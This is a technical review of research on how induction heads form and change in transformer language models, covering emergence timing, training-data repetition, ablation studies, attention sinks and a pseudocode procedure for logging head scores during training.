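Induction heads emerge earlier with longer contexts in the work by Aoyama and colleagues, but later in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context adds tokens to each update, contains more repeated pairs of tokens to learn from, and makes the right token harder to find among more distractors.

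Only the last of these can apply to the task that Muşat and colleagues analysed. Each update already uses the entire data distribution, so longer sequences can't make the gradient more accurate. The model also makes only one prediction per sequence, regardless of length.

In ordinary text, the first two effects seem to dominate at first, but they probably level off. In runs with a batch of 128 and contexts up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that emergence started coming later again at the longest contexts. They aren't sure what causes this reversal or whether it is systematic. They warn that the formula may hold only up to the point where the reversal begins. For a batch of 1,024 and a context of 8,192, the formula predicts emergence after about 165 updates, but that number is unreliable because the longest context in the fit was 2,048.

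### How much repetition the data needs

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and context length fixed and changed the share of training sequences in which some pair of tokens occurs twice. More repetition made the score rise more steeply. It had no clear effect on when the rise began, but an effect is possible, since the correlation was −0.64 over only a handful of runs. When only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

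Induction heads also failed to form with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, where over 95% of sequences contain no repeated pair. Raw scores are misleading for these models because each head has so few positions to attend to. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that the 1% significance threshold was 0.72 for a context of 4, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. A score of 0.3 would be clear evidence of induction in an ordinary model, but it is below the threshold for a model with a context of 8.

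They then measured the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the cat and the dog saw it", four of the ten words are repeats ("the" twice, "cat" once and "saw" once). Only the second "the" is followed by the same word as before. The frequency is therefore 0.4 and the reliability is 0.25.

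Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the statistics of English word pairs, set both numbers to chosen values in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models with a context of 64. Heads formed only above a boundary, which they describe as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability matters more than frequency, because a model gains little from copying if the copied token is usually wrong. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. At a frequency of 0.1, the reliability has to be about 0.37 for heads to form.

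The boundary doesn't transfer directly to real text. At a context length of 64, the web text in the main experiments has an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. Under the formula, induction heads should need a reliability of about 0.30, yet they formed on that text, possibly because the artificial text repeats all tokens at the same rates. Real text may concentrate its reliable repeats in names and set phrases, and a head could learn from those even when the average is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much real words differ in this way.

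Comparisons between datasets are still informative. With sequences of 1,024 tokens and GPT-2's tokenizer, Aoyama and colleagues measured these averages:

| Dataset | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web text) | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb (web text) | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma (mixed) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The Pile (mixed) | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The main experiments used CC-100, while Pythia was trained on the Pile. If repetition affects the slope in large models as it does in small ones, the induction scores of two runs with identical settings but different data could start rising at the same time and reach a threshold at quite different times. The tokenizer also matters, because one with a small vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and the pieces repeat.

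Repetition alone wasn't enough to raise the prefix-matching score. In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from distributions in which the current token has no influence on the next, then set the frequency and reliability of repetition to 0.9. No head developed a high prefix-matching score, but copying scores and associative recall were high. A model with a flat prefix-matching score may therefore still be able to copy from its context. The researchers don't know how these models recall the repeated tokens.

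### The order in which the scores rise

During ordinary training, the prefix-matching score, the copying score and the mean rank of the correct token all change at about the same time. Recall accuracy rises later because it counts only the tokens that the model ranks first. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to each measure, and their coefficients give these emergence points, in updates:

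| Measure | B = 16, C = 1,024 | B = 1,024, C = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | 2,900 | 410 |
| Copying | 3,200 | 430 |
| Mean rank | 3,400 | 320 |
| Recall accuracy | 9,200 | 450 |

The prefix-matching values differ slightly from the earlier ones because they use unrounded exponents. With small batches, accuracy takes about three times as long to start rising as the head scores do. At Pythia's settings, the fitted points are so close together that errors in the formula could change their order.

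Accuracy can also make a run look like a failure when it isn't. In the run with a batch size of 512, accuracy stayed so low that the model appeared unable to do the task, even though the mean rank had improved abruptly. That run had only about 1,900 updates in its billion tokens. The head scores should emerge after about 800 updates and accuracy after about 1,200, which leaves little time for the correct token to reach first place.

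### Which training samples matter

Since the score jumps at a particular time, it is natural to wonder whether the model met some unusual data just before. Chen and colleagues tested this by estimating how much each training sample strengthens a given head. Their estimate is

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where f measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences, L(z) is the training loss on sample z, and H describes the curvature of the loss. All the derivatives involve only the head's own matrices.

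If H is the identity matrix, the formula compares the direction that strengthens the head with the direction in which a sample moves the weights. Suppose ∇f is (2, 1), so increasing the first weight strengthens the head twice as much as increasing the second. A sample with a loss gradient of (−1, 0) makes training increase the first weight, and its influence is 2. A sample with a loss gradient of (1, −2) lowers the first weight and raises the second by twice as much. These effects on the head cancel, so the sample's influence is 0.

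The most influential samples were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Samples that strengthened one induction head generally strengthened the others too, and had roughly a tenth as much effect on other kinds of head.

These scores are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining the models. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the rise, and duplicating them brought it forward. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. With either change, the induction scores eventually reached similar levels, so these samples affect how fast the head forms more than how strong it becomes.

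Within the period of training that Chen and colleagues scored, the influential samples were spread about evenly across 100-step intervals instead of clustering around the jump. For the smallest model, that period was steps 1,000 to 1,999. In that model, they replaced the influential samples of steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400, or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets were more effective than random samples.

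They also discarded a random 95% of the samples in the formation window, which effectively reduces Pythia's batch from 1,024 to about 51. The score still rose noticeably. Aoyama and colleagues' formula suggests that a run with such a small batch would need about three times as many updates, so slower growth is roughly as expected.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the head's formation depends on steady accumulation and that the jump comes once the model has seen enough tokens. The even spread supports steady accumulation. A fixed token count fits the other evidence less well, because Aoyama and colleagues predict emergence points ranging from tens of millions of tokens to nearly a billion, depending on the batch and context. In the toy calculation with three parts, steady training on unchanging data produced a jump without any threshold in the data.

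Researchers can use the same method to speed up formation. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the most influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction scores at the end of the formation window by 10 to 16% in four model sizes. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model raised the 160-million-parameter model's score by about 10%, compared with 3% for patterns from the larger model itself. For ordinary samples, spreading the additions out worked better than inserting them all at once.

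### When the rise is late or missing

A late rise should first be checked against the run's own settings. A run with small batches may need thousands more updates than Pythia did, and a run with very large batches may need many more tokens. Given the formula's errors, a rise that takes less than about twice as long as predicted is weak evidence of a problem. If the rise starts on time but is slow, the data may contain few reliable repeats. An unusual learning rate could also be the cause, though these experiments didn't test it.

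If the induction score hasn't risen after several times the expected number of updates, the scoring code is worth checking first. An off-by-one offset can hide a perfect induction head, and recall accuracy can stay near zero after the head scores have risen. A truly flat score in a model with at least two layers suggests that something prevents the circuit from forming or being useful. The training sequences may be too short or contain too little repetition, or a bug in the attention mask or position encoding may keep heads from attending to the previous token.

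Looking for a bad batch just before the expected step is unlikely to help, because the jump in induction score doesn't depend on particular samples arriving at that time. Induction heads kept forming even with 95% of the samples removed.

A flat score also doesn't show that the model has stopped developing, since parts of the circuit can strengthen long before their combined effect is visible. Some weight measurements may detect this strengthening earlier than induction scores.

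An early rise in the induction score also doesn't indicate a better model. With the context length fixed at 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed in fewer updates when batches were larger. But the validation loss after a billion tokens improved only up to a batch size of 64 and was worse with larger batches.

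## 2024–2026: what a high induction score means, and whether it lasts

A high induction score shows that a head attends to the positions that induction requires. If the copying score is high too, it shows that the head also copies the tokens at those positions. Trainers usually want to know the broader question of whether the model can learn from its context, and studies since 2024 disagree about how much induction heads contribute to this ability. Other studies tracked individual heads through training and found that some with the highest scores early on later lost their high scores.

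### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two abilities. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss from an early to a late position in ordinary text, which the in-context learning score measures. More often, the term means few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task followed by a new case. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo".

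Literal induction can't produce this answer. At the last colon, an induction head would attend to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, "Athens" and "Beijing", and copying either would be wrong. Copying suits other few-shot tasks better, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", where the examples already contain the right label for a new review and the model only has to select it.

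### Removing induction heads from large models

Crosbie and Shutova (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, 2024) tested few-shot learning in two fully trained models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1%, then the top 3% (about 10 and 30 of Llama's 1,024 heads). They removed each head by replacing its output with its average output on unrelated text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

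In a further test, they left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction needs. The heads could no longer attend to tokens that came after earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one, such as the labels after earlier colons.

One task used four-letter sequences. A sequence that repeats a pair of letters, like "Q A Q A", has the label "Foo", and a random one, like "F I O E", has the label "Bar". The models saw ten labelled sequences and had to label another. Because there are two labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

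| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Only their induction attention blocked | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| 1% random heads removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Only their induction attention blocked | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| 3% random heads removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Removing about ten heads lowered Llama's accuracy by three quarters of the gap between its full accuracy and guessing. Blocking the heads' attention pattern did nearly as much damage, so the heads seem to matter because of what they attend to. In InternLM2, blocking 3% of the heads did more damage than removing them. This may be because a blocked head still writes to the residual stream, but from the wrong positions, whereas a removed head contributes only a harmless average.

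Crosbie and Shutova also used standard language tasks. A model can often do these without any examples, so they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of induction heads eliminated 63.8% of that improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Most other tasks showed the same pattern, but hate-speech detection with Llama did not.

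This is strong evidence that few-shot learning in large models can depend on induction heads. However, all the tasks were classification, and the examples covered every class, so the correct label was always in the prompt. A copying mechanism should help most on few-shot tasks like these.

### Function-vector heads

Todd and colleagues and, independently, Hendel and colleagues had found another mechanism for few-shot learning. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples. Researchers call the heads that write such vectors function-vector heads, and they find them as follows:

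1. Average a head's output over many correct prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measure how much the model's output shifts toward the correct answer.

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's function-vector score on that prompt is 0.15. This score measures an effect on the model's output, unlike the prefix-matching score.

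In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Even so, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, so the two scores still tend to go together.

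That correlation makes ablations hard to interpret, since removing heads with high induction scores may also remove some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second set of ablations in which they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. They present the results mainly in plots, which show this pattern for the larger models:

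| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | In-context learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads that are not function-vector heads | falls about as much as for random heads | falls more |
| Function-vector heads that are not induction heads | falls much more | falls less |

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. The gap widened with model size.

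*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the same crossed pattern in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer, one started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. Induction heads still contributed to few-shot learning. At larger ablation fractions, removing them hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

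The same experiment helps explain the right-hand column of the table. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions. The in-context learning score is the difference between the losses at two positions, so an equal increase at both cancels out.

### Why the ablation studies disagree

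Much of the conflict between the 2022 work and Yin and Steinhardt arises because they use "in-context learning" to mean different things. That can't explain why Yin and Steinhardt also conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, since both papers measured few-shot accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads acting as both induction and function-vector heads. This may be part of the explanation, but in the seven models with no overlap between the two types, sparing the function-vector heads makes no difference until one removes more than 2% of heads, and Crosbie and Shutova saw large effects at 1%. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap in Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B.

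The choice of tasks probably matters more. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer always appears in the prompt, but Yin and Steinhardt drew on tasks that Todd and colleagues collected, and in many of those the answer need not appear there.

### Heads that change from one kind to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both scores through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000 of 143,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

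One explanation for the falling induction scores is that induction helps a head learn a more useful mechanism, which then replaces it. Another is that these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now split between the two. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction isn't a necessary stage for every head.

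Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at about the time induction heads formed, long before the function-vector scores rose. That could mean that few-shot learning needs induction heads to get started, or only that both develop early. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a finished model can't establish what caused an ability to develop, so testing this requires changing the training.

### Training without a reward for copying

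Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained a model that got no reward for induction. They call the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the loss at position j whenever the last two tokens have already appeared together, that is, if for some earlier i

(x(i−1), x(i)) = (x(j−1), x(j))

In "the cat saw the cat and the dog", the rule excludes only the second "cat", which an induction head could have predicted. The model still reads the word as context. The rule excluded 31.7% of tokens in the Pile, the dataset used for Pythia. Şahin and colleagues used Pythia's settings to train two 1-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights, one with the rule and one without. Each trained for about 20,000 steps, or 40 billion tokens.

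The Hapax model was much worse at copying, with 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model on repeated random tokens. The two models also differed significantly on 24 tasks that require picking the answer out of the prompt, and the Hapax model did worse on 23 of them.

Tasks that usually require a new answer gave mixed results. These are some of the accuracies with five examples:

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
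|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Person to occupation | 18.3% | 4.6% |
| News topic | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |

A later version of the study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), reports that the two models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and that the Hapax model did better on 13 of them. The collapse on sentiment fits Crosbie and Shutova's results, because sentiment has few labels and the right one is usually in the prompt. When the researchers used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one, the Hapax model did better on 26 of 28 tasks, and both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time.

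The second count overstates how good the Hapax model is. With the correct answer removed from the examples, copying can only hurt, so the test penalises copying even though it would help in many real prompts. The results do show that a model can learn to produce new answers from examples without first becoming good at copying. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and mattered for these tasks.

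### What the sudden rise in the in-context learning score measured

The ordinary model's in-context learning score rose suddenly, as in 2022. The Hapax model's score got worse during training and ended below zero. Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, both models' scores rose gradually to about the same level.

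The sudden rise therefore seems to come almost entirely from tokens that repeat an earlier phrase. A trainer who sees it can conclude that the model has learned to copy, but can conclude little about how well the model uses context when nothing repeats. Computing the score only on unrepeated tokens measures that separately.

### What Hapax leaves in place

The training rule removes the reward for copying and also trains the model not to copy. Suppose that "Marie Curie" has already appeared and the model reads "Marie" again. The loss ignores the next token if it is "Curie", so the model is trained here only when some other token follows, and it learns that "Curie" is wrong. A head that finds "Curie" and lowers its logit then reduces the loss.

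The Hapax model seems to have learned to suppress repeated tokens. Among its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Those ten heads still averaged a prefix-matching score of 40%, against 61% in the ordinary model, and one scored near 100%. Hapax is therefore a good test of whether few-shot learning needs copying, but a weaker test of whether it needs heads that match earlier tokens.

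Şahin and colleagues investigated why any matching survived. They took layer 4's output from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer had previous-token heads but no strong induction heads, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest after the insertion were also among the top five in the trained model. Some heads thus start with a slight tendency to match, which appears once an earlier layer supplies the previous token.

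Sahin and colleagues also trained a stricter model, which ignored pairs of similar tokens as well and so excluded 52.5% of the text. They reported that it beat the ordinary model on only 7 of 24 tasks, or 16 of 26 when the examples excluded the answer. This weaker result is hard to interpret because the stricter rule removes much useful text as well as copying. The main comparison is also limited to one pair of models at a single size.

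### A selectivity ratio for every head

Finished models and average scores don't show whether the same heads remain induction heads throughout training. In a single-author preprint, Xu screened every head of three models at successive checkpoints, using about ten checkpoints each for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and eight for OLMoE 1B-7B.

The test input has 256 random tokens, with a pair A B somewhere in the middle and a second A later on. Xu measures each head's attention from the second A and averages over 2,000 such sequences. The selectivity ratio is

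selectivity = attention to B / average attention to other positions

and a head counts as part of the induction circuit if its ratio exceeds 50. Suppose a head gives B a weight of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 over 250 positions, or 0.0024 each. Its ratio is 0.4 / 0.0024, or about 167. A weight of only 0.17 on B is enough to reach 50, so the threshold is less demanding than it sounds. The ratio also depends on the length of the sequence, which means that one can't compare it with a prefix-matching score or with ratios from other lengths.

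Xu computes similar ratios for other patterns, such as attention to the previous token, to the first token of the text, or to an earlier copy of the current token. A single head can pass more than one of these tests.

### Early and late induction heads

Xu compared the heads that passed the induction test when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with thresholds from 30 to 100.

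| Model | Head | Ratio when the circuit appeared | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |
| Pythia 1B | layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | layer 5, head 7 | 164 | about 50 |
| OLMo 1B | layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |

The two heads with the highest ratios early in OLMoE's training later lost the pattern almost completely. In OLMo, no head left the circuit. Its final circuit has three heads, so an overlap of a third means one early head remained and two others joined it. The same overlap reflects heads being replaced in OLMoE but only added in OLMo. With circuits this small, a single head crossing the threshold changes the overlap a lot.

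By 6 billion tokens, 2% of the way through training, two of Pythia's three final heads had passed the test, but so had other heads, some of which later dropped out. Tracing only the final heads backward would miss this turnover and could make the circuit look nearly complete at that point.

Several other studies suggest the same. Şahin and colleagues trained their ordinary model with Pythia 1B's settings and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Many of its heads had prefix-matching scores that spiked early and then decayed. Chen and colleagues found a kind of compensation between heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, where some heads' induction scores fell considerably while others' rose. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, the scores mostly moved together.

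Heads that do work other than induction also turn over. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed the heads that OLMo 7B uses to recall facts. The answer-specific heads overlapped by only 0.2 between the last two checkpoints it examined, while the more general heads stayed much the same.

Growing a model by duplicating layers can preserve early induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* traced the twelve strongest induction heads in the final grown model back to four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the twelve came from two of those four heads, both of which had high induction scores before the first duplication. Because the analysis started from the final heads and worked backward, it can't show how many early induction heads disappeared.

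### What happens to the heads that drop out

A head that no longer attends to B might still contribute to induction. To test this, Xu set the outputs of groups of heads to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy in predicting B changed. As a control for each group, Xu did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Xu found that some heads turned into attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with no useful token to attend to can put its weight there. Xu found that other heads became duplicate-token heads, which, in a sequence A B ... A, attend from the second A to the first A instead of to B.

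| Heads removed | Change when the circuit appeared | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three that became sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: all that dropped out | −10.3 points | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: layer 10, head 2, became a sink | not measured | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: layer 6, head 1, became a duplicate-token head | not measured | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: layer 3, head 15, always a duplicate-token head | not measured | −3.2 |

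The heads that became sinks no longer affected induction, but the duplicate-token heads did. The head in the last row never had an induction ratio above 1, yet removing it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for the random controls. Screening for attention to B can therefore miss heads that induction depends on.

It is less clear how a duplicate-token head helps. The two-head circuit of 2021 doesn't contain one. Pointer arithmetic uses one, but it also needs position information in the residual stream, which OLMoE, following Llama's design, doesn't add directly. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way, so the finding is based on a few heads in one training run.

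The accuracies also raise a question about Xu's conclusion that the ability stays stable while the heads change. At the end of training, the models predicted B correctly only 4 to 5% of the time. Removing heads when the circuit first appeared lowered accuracy by about 10 points in Pythia and OLMoE, so their accuracy must have been at least 10% then. Induction therefore became weaker, at least on this test. A drop of 3 or 4 points at the end is most of the remaining accuracy, and Xu warns that a single random control could move the result by several points.

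"Became a sink" describes how a head behaves at a repeated token in random text. Some of Xu's inactive heads might still be useful on few-shot prompts, since Yin and Steinhardt saw Pythia heads change from induction heads to function-vector heads. Xu didn't test such prompts, and nobody appears to have checked whether the inactive heads are the ones that make this change.

### Attention sinks form separately

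Attention sinks are common by the end of training. Xu counts a head as a sink if the first token is its strongest pattern, with a ratio of at least 30. By that measure, sinks make up 58% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 81% in OLMo 1B and 76% in OLMoE. They appear first in the middle layers and spread outward, but none are in the first two layers at any checkpoint.

They also become common much later than induction heads, at least in the two Ai2 models:

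| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with at least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| First checkpoint with 10% sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| First checkpoint with 50% sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Induction heads and attention sinks thus seem to develop separately, although both appear as sharp attention patterns. In OLMoE, the gap between them is at least the factor of 21 in the table, because the first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and the induction heads may have formed much earlier. In Pythia, the first sinks and the induction heads appear at the same sampled checkpoint, so their order is unknown.

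The share of OLMo's heads with sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, which Xu calls a sharp transition. OLMoE's share rose more gradually. OLMo's change may have been sharp, but the interval covers 147 billion tokens. Ai2 published OLMo checkpoints about every 2 billion tokens, so testing a few from that interval would show how sudden the change was.

Attention-sink heads rarely become another type of head. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head left the group during that growth. Sink behavior can also cause a monitor that labels each head by its strongest pattern to miss induction heads, because a head may pass the induction test and still attend more to the first token.

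### A signal that rises before selectivity

Xu also reports a measurement that rises before a head begins to match. It uses the head's output at the second A in each of the 2,000 sequences, stacked into a matrix with one row per sequence. The singular values σ_i of this matrix give the strength of the output along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From them one computes

p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

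PR = exp( −Σ p_i · ln p_i )

The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions in which the head's output varies. Two equally strong directions give 2. If one direction has 90% of the total and another has 10%, the result is 1.4. A head that copies B needs many directions, because B is a different token in each sequence.

For Pythia's strongest induction head, layer 4, head 4, the two measurements developed like this:

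| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 299.89 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio was already high at 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity first exceeded 50 at the 6.29-billion-token checkpoint, which Xu describes as a twelvefold lead. But this series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, so selectivity may have passed 50 earlier. In a separate test of the threshold, Xu also reports that the most selective head in Pythia 1B had a selectivity ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

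If that was the same head, it crossed the threshold between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, and the lead shrinks to a factor of two to four. The earlier date also fits the other evidence better. Yin and Steinhardt saw Pythia's induction heads emerge around step 1,000, and Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that prefix matching starts to rise at about 0.8 billion tokens.

A smaller lead would still be useful to a trainer. Xu found that the participation ratio was elevated at or before the threshold crossing in all ten final induction heads examined across the three models. But a high ratio isn't specific to induction. A head that copies the current token would also write something different for each sequence, and when layer 4, head 4 first reached a high ratio, it was attending to B less than to an average position.

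*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a companion paper by Xu, reports that general-purpose heads in the first two layers dominate when heads are ranked by participation ratio summed over training. Xu's methods paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), therefore uses the participation ratio only as a first step, then screens heads for selectivity and compares ablating them as a group with ablating random heads. A trainer using the participation ratio as an early warning would also need to know how many heads with a rising ratio never become induction heads, which Xu doesn't report.

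## Logging both readouts in a training run

Most of the studies so far could use only the checkpoints that developers had published. Someone training a model can instead run a small set of test sequences repeatedly during training and record both readouts each time. The example here uses Pythia 1B's configuration: 16 layers with eight heads each, residual vectors of 2,048 numbers, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and batches of 2.1 million tokens.

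### The probe set

A probe set is a fixed collection of test sequences, unrelated to the trained classifiers also called probes. The probe set here has 32 sequences of about 100 tokens each, or about 3,200 tokens in total.

| Part | Sequences | Scored positions |
|---|---|---|
| A block of 50 random tokens, shown twice | 12 | 588 |
| The same, but with other random tokens as the first copy | 4 | 196 |
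| Natural text in which pairs of tokens recur | 8 | about 40 |
| The same text, with the earlier pair broken up | 8 | about 40 |

Whole blocks work better than single pairs. On the single-pair test in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, fully trained 1B models predict the right token only 1 to 5% of the time, which leaves little room to measure a drop in accuracy from removing a head.

The random tokens should be moderately common, because the embedding of a rarely seen token is still close to its initial value, and a head may not be able to match it yet. Drawing the tokens without replacement ensures that each has only one earlier match.

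The non-repeating random sequences identify heads that attend a fixed distance back. With blocks of 50 tokens, the right position is always 49 tokens back, so a head that always attends there gets a perfect prefix-matching score without comparing any tokens. It scores just as high when the first block contains different tokens, whereas an induction head's score drops sharply. These sequences also give the loss on the same second block when there is no earlier copy of it.

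The evaluation includes natural text because Xu leaves open whether the timings measured on random tokens hold for ordinary language. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* picked positions in web text where the next token had appeared earlier, but "the" meets that condition in almost any passage. A stricter condition is that the current and next tokens appeared earlier as a pair. For "Marie Curie met Marie", the control could be "Pierre Curie met Marie". If the model predicts "Curie" equally well in both, the repeated pair does not explain the prediction.

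For each scored position, the trainer saves the query position q, the source position s and the answer a. In "Marie Curie met Marie", q is 4, s is 2 and a is "Curie". In the repeated sequences, the token at s−1 must equal the token at q, and the token at s must equal a. Checking this once before training starts catches off-by-one errors.

Reusing the same tokens at every step keeps sampling noise out of the comparison between steps, but the absolute values are still uncertain. At a recall of 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the 588 random positions and 8 points for the 40 natural ones, even if the positions are independent. A trainer who cares about recall on natural text should measure it on a larger sample.

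### One logging step

```
load the saved sequences and their (q, s, a) triples

at each scheduled step:
    run the model on every sequence, without dropout or gradients
    for each (q, s, a):
        final = softmax(logits at q)
        record loss on a, rank of a, and whether a ranks first
        for each head:
            match = attention from q to s
            floor = attention from q to q-d, for d = 6 to 45
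            z     = effect of the head's OV output from s on the
                    sequence's tokens, minus the vocabulary average
            write = z[a]
            copy  = 2 * relu(z[a]) / sum(relu(z)) - 1
        for each layer:
            p = softmax(U * Norm(residual vector at q))
            record rank of a in p, and KL(final || p)
    average within each part of the probe set
    save with the step, tokens seen and learning rate
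```

The code leaves the attention weight out of `copy`, so `match` measures where the head attends and `copy` measures what it would write if it attended there. The `write` value keeps the sign and size of the effect, which the copying score discards. If no token has a positive effect, the division fails and the trainer can record a missing value. The `floor` values are for the noise threshold described below and are needed only for the repeated random blocks.

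It is also worth recording each head's attention to the previous token, the first token and the earlier copy of the current token. These measurements take no extra computation and help explain why a head's induction score falls. The in-context learning score needs texts of at least 500 tokens, so it is best computed alongside the ordinary validation loss.

The final unembedding doesn't exist until training ends, so a trainer can't use it for a fixed comparison during the run. Saving the residual vectors at the 588 random positions solves this, because the trainer can decode them with any later unembedding and normalisation. The vectors take up 77 megabytes per logging step in 32-bit format, compared with 4 gigabytes for the model's weights.

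### Attention weights and number formats

The match score needs attention weights, which fast attention code often doesn't return. *Attention backends*, a page in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, explains that basic attention builds the full matrix of weights in memory, while optimised versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. An optimised version may therefore never build the full matrix.

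A forum user reports in *[Whisper] Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options* that two optimised versions of the speech model Whisper reject requests for attention weights. This is weak evidence about other models, and library behaviour changes between versions, so it is best to test the installed version. Each row of the returned weights should sum to one.

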